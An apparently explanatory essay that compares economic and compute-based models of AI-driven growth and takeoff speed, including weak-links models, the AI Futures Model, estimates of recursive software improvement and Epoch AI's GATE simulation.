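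Results also depend heavily on what displaced workers do next. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that if AI made all cognitive work free and unlimited, output would rise by only about 19 percent with σ = 0.3. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP and hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If the freed inputs could spread evenly over the remaining tasks, the formula above would allow a gain of up to 78 percent. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP also rises by 19 percent. That matches the case without reallocation at an elasticity of 0.2. With free movement, the limit at that elasticity would be a rise of about 140 percent. An office worker needs time to become an electrician, so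 the low figures are more relevant to the first few years than to the following decades.

### Weak links, past and future

Jones and Tonetti look in the data for "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest. Their most striking example is computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent in the dot-com era to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as an elasticity below one implies.

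Their larger exercise measures past automation. They used an AI research tool from OpenAI to list essential tasks in several industries and judge, decade by decade, how many machines had taken over. In the US private business sector, the share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Past growth came from moving more tasks to these improving machines. If machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity since then.

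This result depends heavily on the AI tool's judgements. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. The true advantage could still be large at the lower rate, but the data would no longer show it.

To make projections, they add an idea production function in which λ/φ is one third, almost the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's value. They run the model with two calibrations, one in which machines keep improving as they have across private business and one in which machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry.

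| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Infinite output in the model | Only if machines can do every task, and then only after 2100 | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the private business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3 percent. In this calibration, the paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so whether some jobs always stay human matters only in the next century.

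The computer-industry case is much closer to what technologists expect. In his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones gave newer growth rates for this case of 4.7 percent at the start, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13.0 percent in 2040. So even a model in which weak links strongly limit growth can reach double digits within 15 years. The dates are not forecasts, because the simulated economy starts out growing more than twice as fast as the real one. An economy that switched to computer-like progress today would reach each growth rate later.

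A single number, Φ, summarises the model's feedback from output to ideas to automation and back to output. If Φ is below one, growth per person settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, and if it is above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19 percent growth in the very long run, but 0.90 would give 9 percent. The historical data cannot distinguish between 0.90, 0.95 and a value just above one, so we can infer little from them about the distant future. The model's prediction of a slow start is easier to defend, since even with a Φ of 2, growth takes about 40 years to explode.

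Their equations also give a quick check on scenarios. If labour's share of income stays constant, growth per person is roughly x/(1 − σ), where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Gains from people getting better at their tasks add a little. The historical x of 1.7 percent and a σ of 0.3 give growth of 2.4 percent. For growth of 10 percent, x has to be about 7 percent, which is four times the historical rate and well above the 4.2 percent in the computer industry. For growth of 30 percent, x has to be about 21 percent, so a writer proposing such a scenario should be able to say which fifth or so of the remaining human work machines take over in a typical year.

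*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040 because it expects robots to match people at general labour around 2030. Its central argument is that the elasticity matters much less once people are no longer the bottleneck. This is partly right, since machines can expand the energy supply faster than the human workforce can grow, but if energy or construction became the weak link, the elasticity would still determine how much it held back everything else. It matters more when general-purpose robots arrive. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings and looking after confused patients at night for at least several decades. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in their model is specific to AI. Calibrating to past machines is reasonable as long as AI resembles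 them, but it would mislead if AI can learn new tasks without anyone building a new machine for each.

### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas take the disagreement from theory to practice. They are "extremely bullish" on AI's capabilities, but for the next 10 to 15 years they call growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline than double digits, while stressing that this is not a forecast. The five groups of assumptions that they think double-digit growth requires are:

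1. fast automation across the whole economy
2. continued high spending on whatever gets automated
3. buyers for the output, and firms that invest to produce it
4. no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value
5. explosive technology growth because AI automates research

Double-digit growth in the models does not require all five in this form. Automation has to be fast, but it doesn't have to cover every task. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks, and the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15 percent growth with AI doing almost half of cognitive work and no physical work. How fast automation will happen is a harder question, and regulation could slow adoption for years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that holding back AI would take lasting global coordination against strong incentives, while the cost of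 training AI keeps falling. That reply is good for a forecast to 2100 but much weaker over 10 to 15 years, when a few large countries could delay growth considerably through ordinary licensing and liability rules.

The assumption about spending is the strongest part of the case. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. If automated goods receive 40 percent of spending and their output grows 30 percent a year while everything else grows 2 percent, GDP grows about 13 percent. If their share falls to 20 percent, GDP grows less than 8 percent. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people will spend more of their money on goods and services they value because a human provides them, much as spending and workers once moved away from farming. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that such objections underestimate AI that can flexibly replace people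 across a wide range of work. But better AI would not necessarily change the mind of a customer who wants a human teacher rather than a perfect imitation of one.

A better reply is that investment also counts as spending. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines but consumer services still need people. If capital grows 30 percent a year and has a weight of one third in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows 10 percent a year. They set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods to be exactly one. With a lower elasticity, the scarcity of human labour would keep consumption growing slowly, and most of the growth would be in machines.

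Physical inputs raise a similar problem. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris's observation that even ordinary growth of 3.5 percent a year would make the world economy 30 times larger in a century, and that the resources we use now could not support an economy of that size. Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who make such arguments rarely say how much growth the limit permits. Trammell and Korinek add that humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth. The ultimate limits are therefore distant, but mines and power lines take years to build, so a forecast for 2035 has to allow for those delays.

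If machines earned most of the income, growth could continue for a time without mass consumption, but not without investment. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline when workers lose their wages, because workers are also the customers. However, the income that workers lose goes to owners of capital, who can spend it on more machines. Firms would still have to expect that somebody will eventually want what those machines produce. The savings arithmetic above shows how much investment this growth would require.

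The condition about cyber incidents is too strict. Attacks that destroyed a tenth of output every year would make the economy smaller, but they would not slow its growth after the first year. To bring growth down from 20 percent to 8, attacks would have to destroy an additional tenth of the economy's capacity every year. The more plausible danger is that firms become afraid to connect AI to important systems. Jones also warns that weak links make attacks more damaging, because breaking one essential link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it.

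An economy of self-reproducing machines can grow at double-digit rates even with constant technology, if it invests enough and its machines pay for themselves quickly. Today's saving rates and output per unit of capital are far too low for that, and AI-driven research is the most obvious way to improve the machines. A scenario with double-digit growth therefore needs either such research or very high saving.

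Double-digit growth therefore has three firm requirements, which are fast automation, spending that follows it and heavy investment. It also needs some source of better machines and limited damage from attacks. If each assumption independently had the same illustrative 70 percent chance of holding, three would all hold 34 percent of the time, about twice as often as five. Moll and Imas make double-digit growth look less likely than it is by treating partial substitutes as separate requirements. Their judgement about the next 10 to 15 years rests mainly on the speed of automation and the direction of spending, and the historical evidence favours them on both. They also point out that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI, so slow measured growth would not prove that AI had done little for people.

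### The bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which were agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached at least a year earlier. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

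At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. The odds therefore show only that Moll and Ho think the chance is lower and their opponents think it is higher. Their estimates could be further apart than the odds imply, because winnings are worth less to people whom a boom has already made rich. The stakes rise with consumer prices, which corrects for inflation but not for this drop in the value of winnings.

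The bet's threshold is high. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in the year to early 2030. If the population grew half a percent that year, GDP per person would rise about 14.8 percent, and the fast-growth side would narrowly miss it. The bet also leaves much of the disagreement unsettled. If the US economy grew 10 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, Moll would win even though growth had reached the double digits that he and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

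## How do compute-based models test the speed of AI progress?

Growth models take the pace of automation as an input, while compute-based models try to derive it from a chain of causes. Companies spend money on chips. More chips and better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of AI research. The extra research improves algorithms faster, which raises effective compute again. A writer who gives dates for automated coding and for what follows is making claims about several of these links at once, and readers can use the models to check which of those claims are consistent with each other.

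### Davidson's two distances

Most of these models descend from a 2023 report that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The report's results depend mostly on two quantities, both measured in effective compute. The first is the training requirement, the amount needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's default is 10^36 calculations, far more than any training run of the time used. The second is the gap between partial and full automation. Davidson's best guess, given in his summary *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. He interpolates between those two levels of automation. If the steps are even on a logarithmic scale, each additional 10 percent of tasks multiplies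 the required effective compute by about 3.2.

The training requirement mainly sets the date of full automation, and the gap sets how long the final stretch before it takes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown at least twelvefold a year. At twelvefold growth, a gap of 10,000 takes 3.7 years to cross and a gap of 100 takes 1.9 years. Lowering the training requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29, a value some forecasters preferred, brings full automation forward by six years. In Davidson's simulation, AI crosses the gap in about three years and becomes significantly superhuman within another year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports. Once research is partly automated, it speeds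 up the rest of the crossing.

If AI can already do some of the work and full automation needs only a little more effective compute, then the gap between partial and full automation is small. A scenario writer therefore can't assume both a very low compute requirement for full automation and a very wide gap.

Davidson based the training requirement on estimates of the human brain's computing power, which is a loose guide to what it takes to train a machine. His original settings put full automation in 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s once it includes the faster growth of compute and algorithms since he chose those settings. The AI Futures Project keeps most of Davidson's chain but replaces the brain-based estimates with a benchmark trend.

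### From coding to research judgement

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, divides the automation of AI research into three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human at research judgement, or "taste", meaning the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them. The third ends with superintelligence, which the modellers define as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

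The same equations apply throughout. In simplified form, they are:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency (S)

research effort = taste × experiments

growth rate of S = constant × research effort / S^φ

The exponent φ again measures how much harder ideas get to find. Experiments depend on both chips and coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Coding tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. Adding coders in parallel helps less than speeding them up, so having a hundred times as many coders is worth about as much as making each one ten times as fast.

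To estimate when an automated coder will arrive, the modellers extrapolate the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They plot the horizons against effective compute rather than calendar time, because spending on chips and hiring of researchers can't keep growing at recent rates. They must also decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. On AXRP, Lifland gave a 90 percent probability to some acceleration in horizon growth. His main argument is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite, which steady exponential growth never achieves. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

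A small acceleration matters a great deal. Suppose the horizon is 24 working hours and the next doubling takes four months.

| Horizon an automated coder needs | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 32 months | 23 months |
| 125 working years | 53 months | 30 months |

If the trend accelerates, requiring a time horizon of 125 years instead of three delays the date by seven months rather than 21, because the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months anyway. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating trend with a constant one moved the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. A constant trend with the faster, roughly four-month doubling time of recent models moved it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the acceleration parameter alone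 can move the date from 2028 to 2049, and that nobody has defined time horizons well enough to determine its value. The objection is fair, because it's hard to say what success at a three-year task means when a person doing the same job would get feedback from a manager every week.

In the second stage, the model assigns a research taste of 1 to the median researcher at a leading company and 3.7 to the very best. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement. Automated coding speeds up this stage only until the project runs short of chips for experiments.

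The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The guesses include several of the values that matter most.

| Parameter | What it mainly affects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of compute and staff | Date of automated coding | Data, with gaps |
| Recent time-horizon trend | Date of automated coding | METR's measurements |
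| Whether each doubling gets easier | Date of automated coding | Judgement, loosely checked against past data |
| Horizon that an automated coder needs | Date of automated coding | Judgement; suggestions run from a month to a century |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | Time from coding to full research automation | Judgement, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Length of takeoff | Indirect data on how fast AI crossed the human range in other skills |

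Most of the data are about the first stage. The best available evidence on takeoff is an analogy with other skills, so a scenario can differ from the model's median takeoff by years without contradicting any measurement.

### When progress speeds itself up

Once AI does all the research, better software produces more research, which produces better software. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on a ratio. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The idea production function from the previous section, with software efficiency S in place of technology, is:

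growth rate of S = constant × R^λ / S^φ

Research input R now grows in step with S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − φ). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than φ, which we can write as:

r = λ/φ > 1

The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. When r is above one, doubling research input more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles research input again. When r is below one, each round of improvement adds less research input than the next round requires.

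If λ is one and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |

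In the first case, the equations give infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, so physical limits would have to slow progress before then. In the second, progress keeps slowing but never stops. The two paths separate gradually, with the first three doublings taking 32 months in the first case and 43 in the second. Noisy data could easily hide that difference.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, because this ratio settles at r when progress is steady. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. His own estimate is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The numerator is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, and the denominator is the yearly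 growth in laboratory staff, both in logarithms. Counting only staff overstates r. If research input had grown 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, the same software progress would give an r of 0.77.

Tadepalli also argues that r is only half of the condition, because it leaves out tasks that AI cannot yet do. Software efficiency and the share of tasks automated both have to rise fast enough. More efficient software supplies more AI labour, but the tasks left to humans soon limit its effect, while automating more tasks without better efficiency spreads the same chips over more work. To measure the spread of automation, he combines the growth of time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. The automation condition holds comfortably in his central case,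 with a ratio of 3.45 against a required 1. In random draws across the ranges of all his inputs, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of draws.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The finding about automation is also somewhat uncertain. METR's frontier horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, five more doublings would take less than two years and leave people with about 1 percent of the work they do now. But METR chose its test tasks partly because people could finish them and graders could score them. Real research probably contains more long, ill-defined projects, which would slow the spread of automation.

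The AI Futures Model uses taste in place of the number of AI researchers. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, then improvements in taste alone accelerate progress when m is greater than φ. Lifland's median settings put m/φ at 0.79, so each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. The ratio exceeds one in 38 percent of his simulations. Growth in compute and better coding also help, so takeoff can be quick even when m is less than φ. Superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year in 26 percent of his runs and within three years in 43 percent. Lifland raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

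All of this concerns research that AI has largely taken over. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself today, when people still do much of the work. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They take r to be about one, so the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research output, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive while its models gained 16 points, or 9 percent per point. Sustaining the loop would have required nearly a twelvefold gain over those 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high.

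The average may hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and say their result does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Laboratories could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much research output rises with each new model.

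### Experiments need chips too

Even a million AI researchers would make little progress without chips to test new training methods. The calculation of r above includes the chips that run the AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. Tadepalli notes that his model has the same limitation.

How much a fixed supply of chips limits software progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above one, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, and the condition remains r > 1. If it is exactly one, the condition is stricter. For example, r has to exceed two if computing power accounts for half of research effort. If it is below one, fixed chips cap total research effort no matter how many researchers are added, so software progress eventually slows down unless ideas get easier to find.

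The height of that ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. If labour and chips start with equal weights, unlimited researchers at most double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.87, the value in the AI Futures Model, they could raise it as much as 88-fold, before accounting for other diminishing returns. The inputs are complements in both cases, but an 88-fold ceiling leaves room for several years of very fast progress. For a scenario that covers two or three years, the height of the ceiling is therefore more informative than whether the elasticity is above or below one.

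Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that when researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy many more chips per researcher. From 27 yearly observations, they get an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a 10 percent rise in the relative price of labour went along with about 28 percent more computing power per employee. This suggests that the two are easy substitutes.

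The second specification reverses the result. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

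The two results come from the same history. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, but frontier training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending towards computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's first specification, they did so because computing power had become cheaper and could substitute for researchers. In the second, they did so because near-frontier experiments had become more expensive and they couldn't do without them.

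Prices alone can't show which reading is right, and the data on research compute, which matter most, are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. An error in the assumed ratio would do no harm as long as the true ratio stayed constant over the decade. The first estimate is also fragile, since it drops to 0.89, below the threshold of one, when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. A modeller could defend almost any elasticity between zero and two with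 this evidence.

The deeper disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work at full size. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this speeds up research once, but the supply of chips still limits it. To overcome that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, or move to research that needs fewer chips. Evidence on past algorithms suggests that this may be hard. Cunningham and colleagues discuss findings by Gundlach and co-authors that many improvements help mainly at large scale. Gundlach's team estimates that algorithmic efficiency has risen about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If better algorithms need bigger training runs to work, a shortage of chips limits progress even when ideas are plentiful.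 A more optimistic explanation of the findings is that laboratories may have looked for large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips, and AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different ones.

The supply of chips doesn't stay fixed for long. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another, in an economy whose output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simplified version of this condition, software feedback of 0.8 would fade on its own, but another 0.3 from investment in chips would bring the total to 1.1 and make growth accelerate. In the paper's simulation, fully automated software research plus 5 percent automation in other sectors leads to infinite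 growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation spreads fast enough. But the economic feedback is slower because it requires building factories and power plants. A scenario in which superintelligence arrives within months of automated research therefore still depends on software feedback, and so on the disputed elasticity.

### Checking a takeoff

Compute-based models are most useful for testing whether a scenario's pace up to automated coding is consistent with its pace from there to superintelligence. Lifland argues on AXRP that if AI takes over all coding within a year, that step can't have required much more training compute and algorithmic progress. The steps from there to superintelligence would then probably require little as well, because both stretches depend on how much ability AI gains from each increase in effective compute, which is uncertain.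 In the AI Futures Model, 17 percent of all simulations have such strong feedback through taste that each doubling takes less than 70 percent as long as the last. The share is 35 percent among simulations in which AI surpasses human coders in 2027.

A scenario might have AI take over all coding within a year and reach superintelligence ten years later. At recent rates, effective compute would grow 12-fold in the first year and about 62-billion-fold over the next ten. The writer would have to explain why going from automated coding to superintelligence takes so much more compute growth than automating coding did. Such a gap is possible, but nothing in the record of AI so far suggests one.

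The story becomes much more reasonable if its inputs grow more slowly. If training compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 59,000-fold over the ten years. If r is also 0.8, and automated research brings no initial jump in speed, the gain is only about 256-fold. So a writer can combine early automation with slow progress afterwards by stating that chip supplies stall and that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Readers can then compare those two claims with data on chip production and software efficiency.

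Some other explanations for a slowdown fit what researchers already observe. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples in an orchard. The harvest jumps when the robots arrive, then levels off until they can reach higher. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar spurt in which two processes each use half of the computing power. If AI eliminates the computing power one of them needs, overall efficiency only doubles, with no further gains unless AI learns to improve the other process too. A writer who relies on this kind of explanation should name the part of AI development that automation fails to reach. Research judgement is the obvious candidate, and the AI Futures Model makes it a separate stage for that reason.

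Crowding among researchers could also slow progress. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because laboratories have to divide research into tasks and then recombine the results. It still finds that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, so crowding better explains a delay than a permanent slowdown.

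Early automation tends to lead to fast takeoff, but there are exceptions. Even among the simulations with superhuman coders in 2027, about two thirds have weaker feedback than the 70 percent threshold. Part of the link also comes from the modellers' assumption that compute will be growing more slowly by about 2040, which would slow later progress. When people testing the online version of the model delayed automated coding until then, takeoff lengthened to just over four years, whether they slowed the current trend or removed its acceleration. Kokotajlo doubts that late automation would mean a slow takeoff, because companies would own vast numbers of chips by 2040 and whatever method finally worked could spread across all of them at once. A scenario with late automation and a sudden takeoff therefore passes the check if the chips are already there, while one with early automation and a long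 plateau must explain what causes the plateau.

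## What does simulating AI and the economy together add?

These checks on takeoff all take the money for chips as given, and growth models assume that automation has already been paid for. A scenario could therefore pass both kinds of check even if its economy would never have funded its AI. Integrated simulations test for this mismatch by modeling both how AI raises output and how that output funds AI. Climate researchers have long used similar models, called integrated assessment models, to connect the economy with the climate. The best-known integrated simulation for AI is GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025.

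### Once round the loop

GATE starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion. Some of this output pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms. At first, hardware research raises the computing power that a dollar buys by 27.5 percent a year, and software research raises efficiency by 70 percent a year. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs benefit only newly bought chips. Chips and software together determine effective compute, which can either train AI systems or run them.

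Training determines which tasks AI can do. In Epoch AI's documentation, full automation requires 10^36.5 calculations of effective compute, a figure from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates based on the human brain and evolution. AI does about 10 percent of tasks at the start, and that share stays flat until training reaches roughly 10^30.5 calculations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase. Using up to 100,000 times as much computing power to run a system can make up for a training run up to about 300 times too small.

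The computing power left for running AI supplies "digital workers", who can fully replace people in the automated tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and these hold back total output because the elasticity of substitution is only 0.6. The combined labour and ordinary capital produce output, part of which pays for the next round of chips and research. Technology outside AI doesn't improve in GATE, so AI raises growth only by adding workers.

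Epoch AI considers four of the model's more than forty parameters the most important.

| Parameter | Default | Range that Epoch AI considers | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | When automation finishes |
| Share of the remaining distance, in powers of ten, over which automation rises | 55% | 40% to 80% | When automation starts to spread |
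| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | How fast chips get cheaper |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | How fast algorithms improve |

The range for the training requirement spans a factor of 100 million. No measurement of today's economy can narrow it much, because nobody has yet built an AI that does every task.

### How GATE sets investment

A single imaginary decision-maker, the "social planner", makes every investment choice in GATE. Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training and running AI. The planner chooses the path that gives an average household the greatest lifetime benefit from consumption. Benefits count 5 percent less for each year they are delayed, and extra money matters less to richer people. If consumption doubles, an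 additional dollar is worth only 37 percent as much as before. So the planner invests heavily only if the future gain outweighs both effects.

Because no formula gives the best path directly, a computer starts from a guess and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises the household's benefit. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls this method "clunky" and warns that optional additions can make the simulation unstable.

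Without some friction, the planner could buy a decade's worth of chips in the first year. GATE prevents this with adjustment costs, which represent the difficulty of building chip factories and supply chains quickly. If new chips add a fraction x to the existing stock in a year, they cost

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

times their list price, where a is two years and χ is 4 by default. Adding a tenth to the stock costs 1.3 times the list price, adding half costs 3.75 times, and adding as much as already exists costs 10 times. About 30 percent of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

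### The default run and its three brakes

GATE's figure of 23 percent growth in 2027 comes from the default run that Epoch AI described in June 2025. In that run, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. The planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the world saves about 27 percent of its output, so AI would absorb nearly all of those savings unless people consumed much less.

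Epoch AI expected the tasks left to people to hold growth back more than they did. A rough calculation shows why they didn't. Suppose automation rises from 10 to 30 percent of tasks in two years, the automated tasks cost nothing and the capital stock doesn't change. The ceiling formula for unautomated tasks, combined with GATE's production function, then gives these annual growth rates:

| | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers do nothing else |
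|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.61 (default) | 23% | 13% |
| Elasticity of 0.17 (lowest that GATE allows) | 10% | 2% |

In GATE, growth nearly disappears only when tasks are poor substitutes for one another and displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks. Workers who can move add labor to those tasks. Rapid growth therefore depends as much on where displaced workers go as on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists usually argue about.

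Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the model less aggressive. One reduces the return the planner expects from research, since companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure how far automation will go. The last keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Epoch AI turned on all three, with a tenfold reduction in the perceived effect of research spending and even odds that automation would stop at 30 percent. Growth was still 12 percent when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it passed 30 percent around full automation.

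This result is less robust than it sounds because the uncertainty affects only what investors believe. In the simulation, automation always goes as far as the most optimistic possibility they consider, so the addition tests only the case where investors were too cautious. A user can cap automation at a lower level, but Epoch AI's combined run doesn't. That run also keeps the default elasticity, so it doesn't test what happens when workers can't move and tasks are very poor substitutes. Within those limits, it shows that investor caution and immobile workers aren't enough to prevent a boom if full automation is possible and the elasticity is close to the default.

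### What reviewers disputed

The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and recommended it for publication, with several objections. He wrote that relying on a single planner makes the model less useful for studying policy, and he suggested adding taxes and subsidies that push investment away from the planner's choice. In textbook economics, complete and competitive markets reach the same outcome as a planner when no one's decisions spill over onto others. But AI companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries or bear all the harm from the dangers they create, so Golub doubts that they necessarily do too little research.

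In *GATE*, Epoch AI defends the planner as a way to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. It concedes that the model therefore can't represent rivalry, market power or a company that holds back a product. The model also has no wages, prices or interest rates. This seriously limits how it can be tested, because interest rates and share prices would show years in advance whether investors expect such a boom.

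The planner also makes early automation easier because it can pool AI chips in a way that competing companies can't. GATE starts with enough chips for 10^28 calculations a year, 200 times the largest previous training run. The planner can switch half of them to a single run and train a system with 100 times as much compute as that record within a year, without buying a chip. Benzell and Fradkin (2025) make a related objection on their economics podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell would divide the training compute by five, for five leading laboratories that duplicate one another's work. With the default settings, that would reduce the share of tasks automated at any given time by about 10 percentage points, so duplication would delay the boom but not prevent it.

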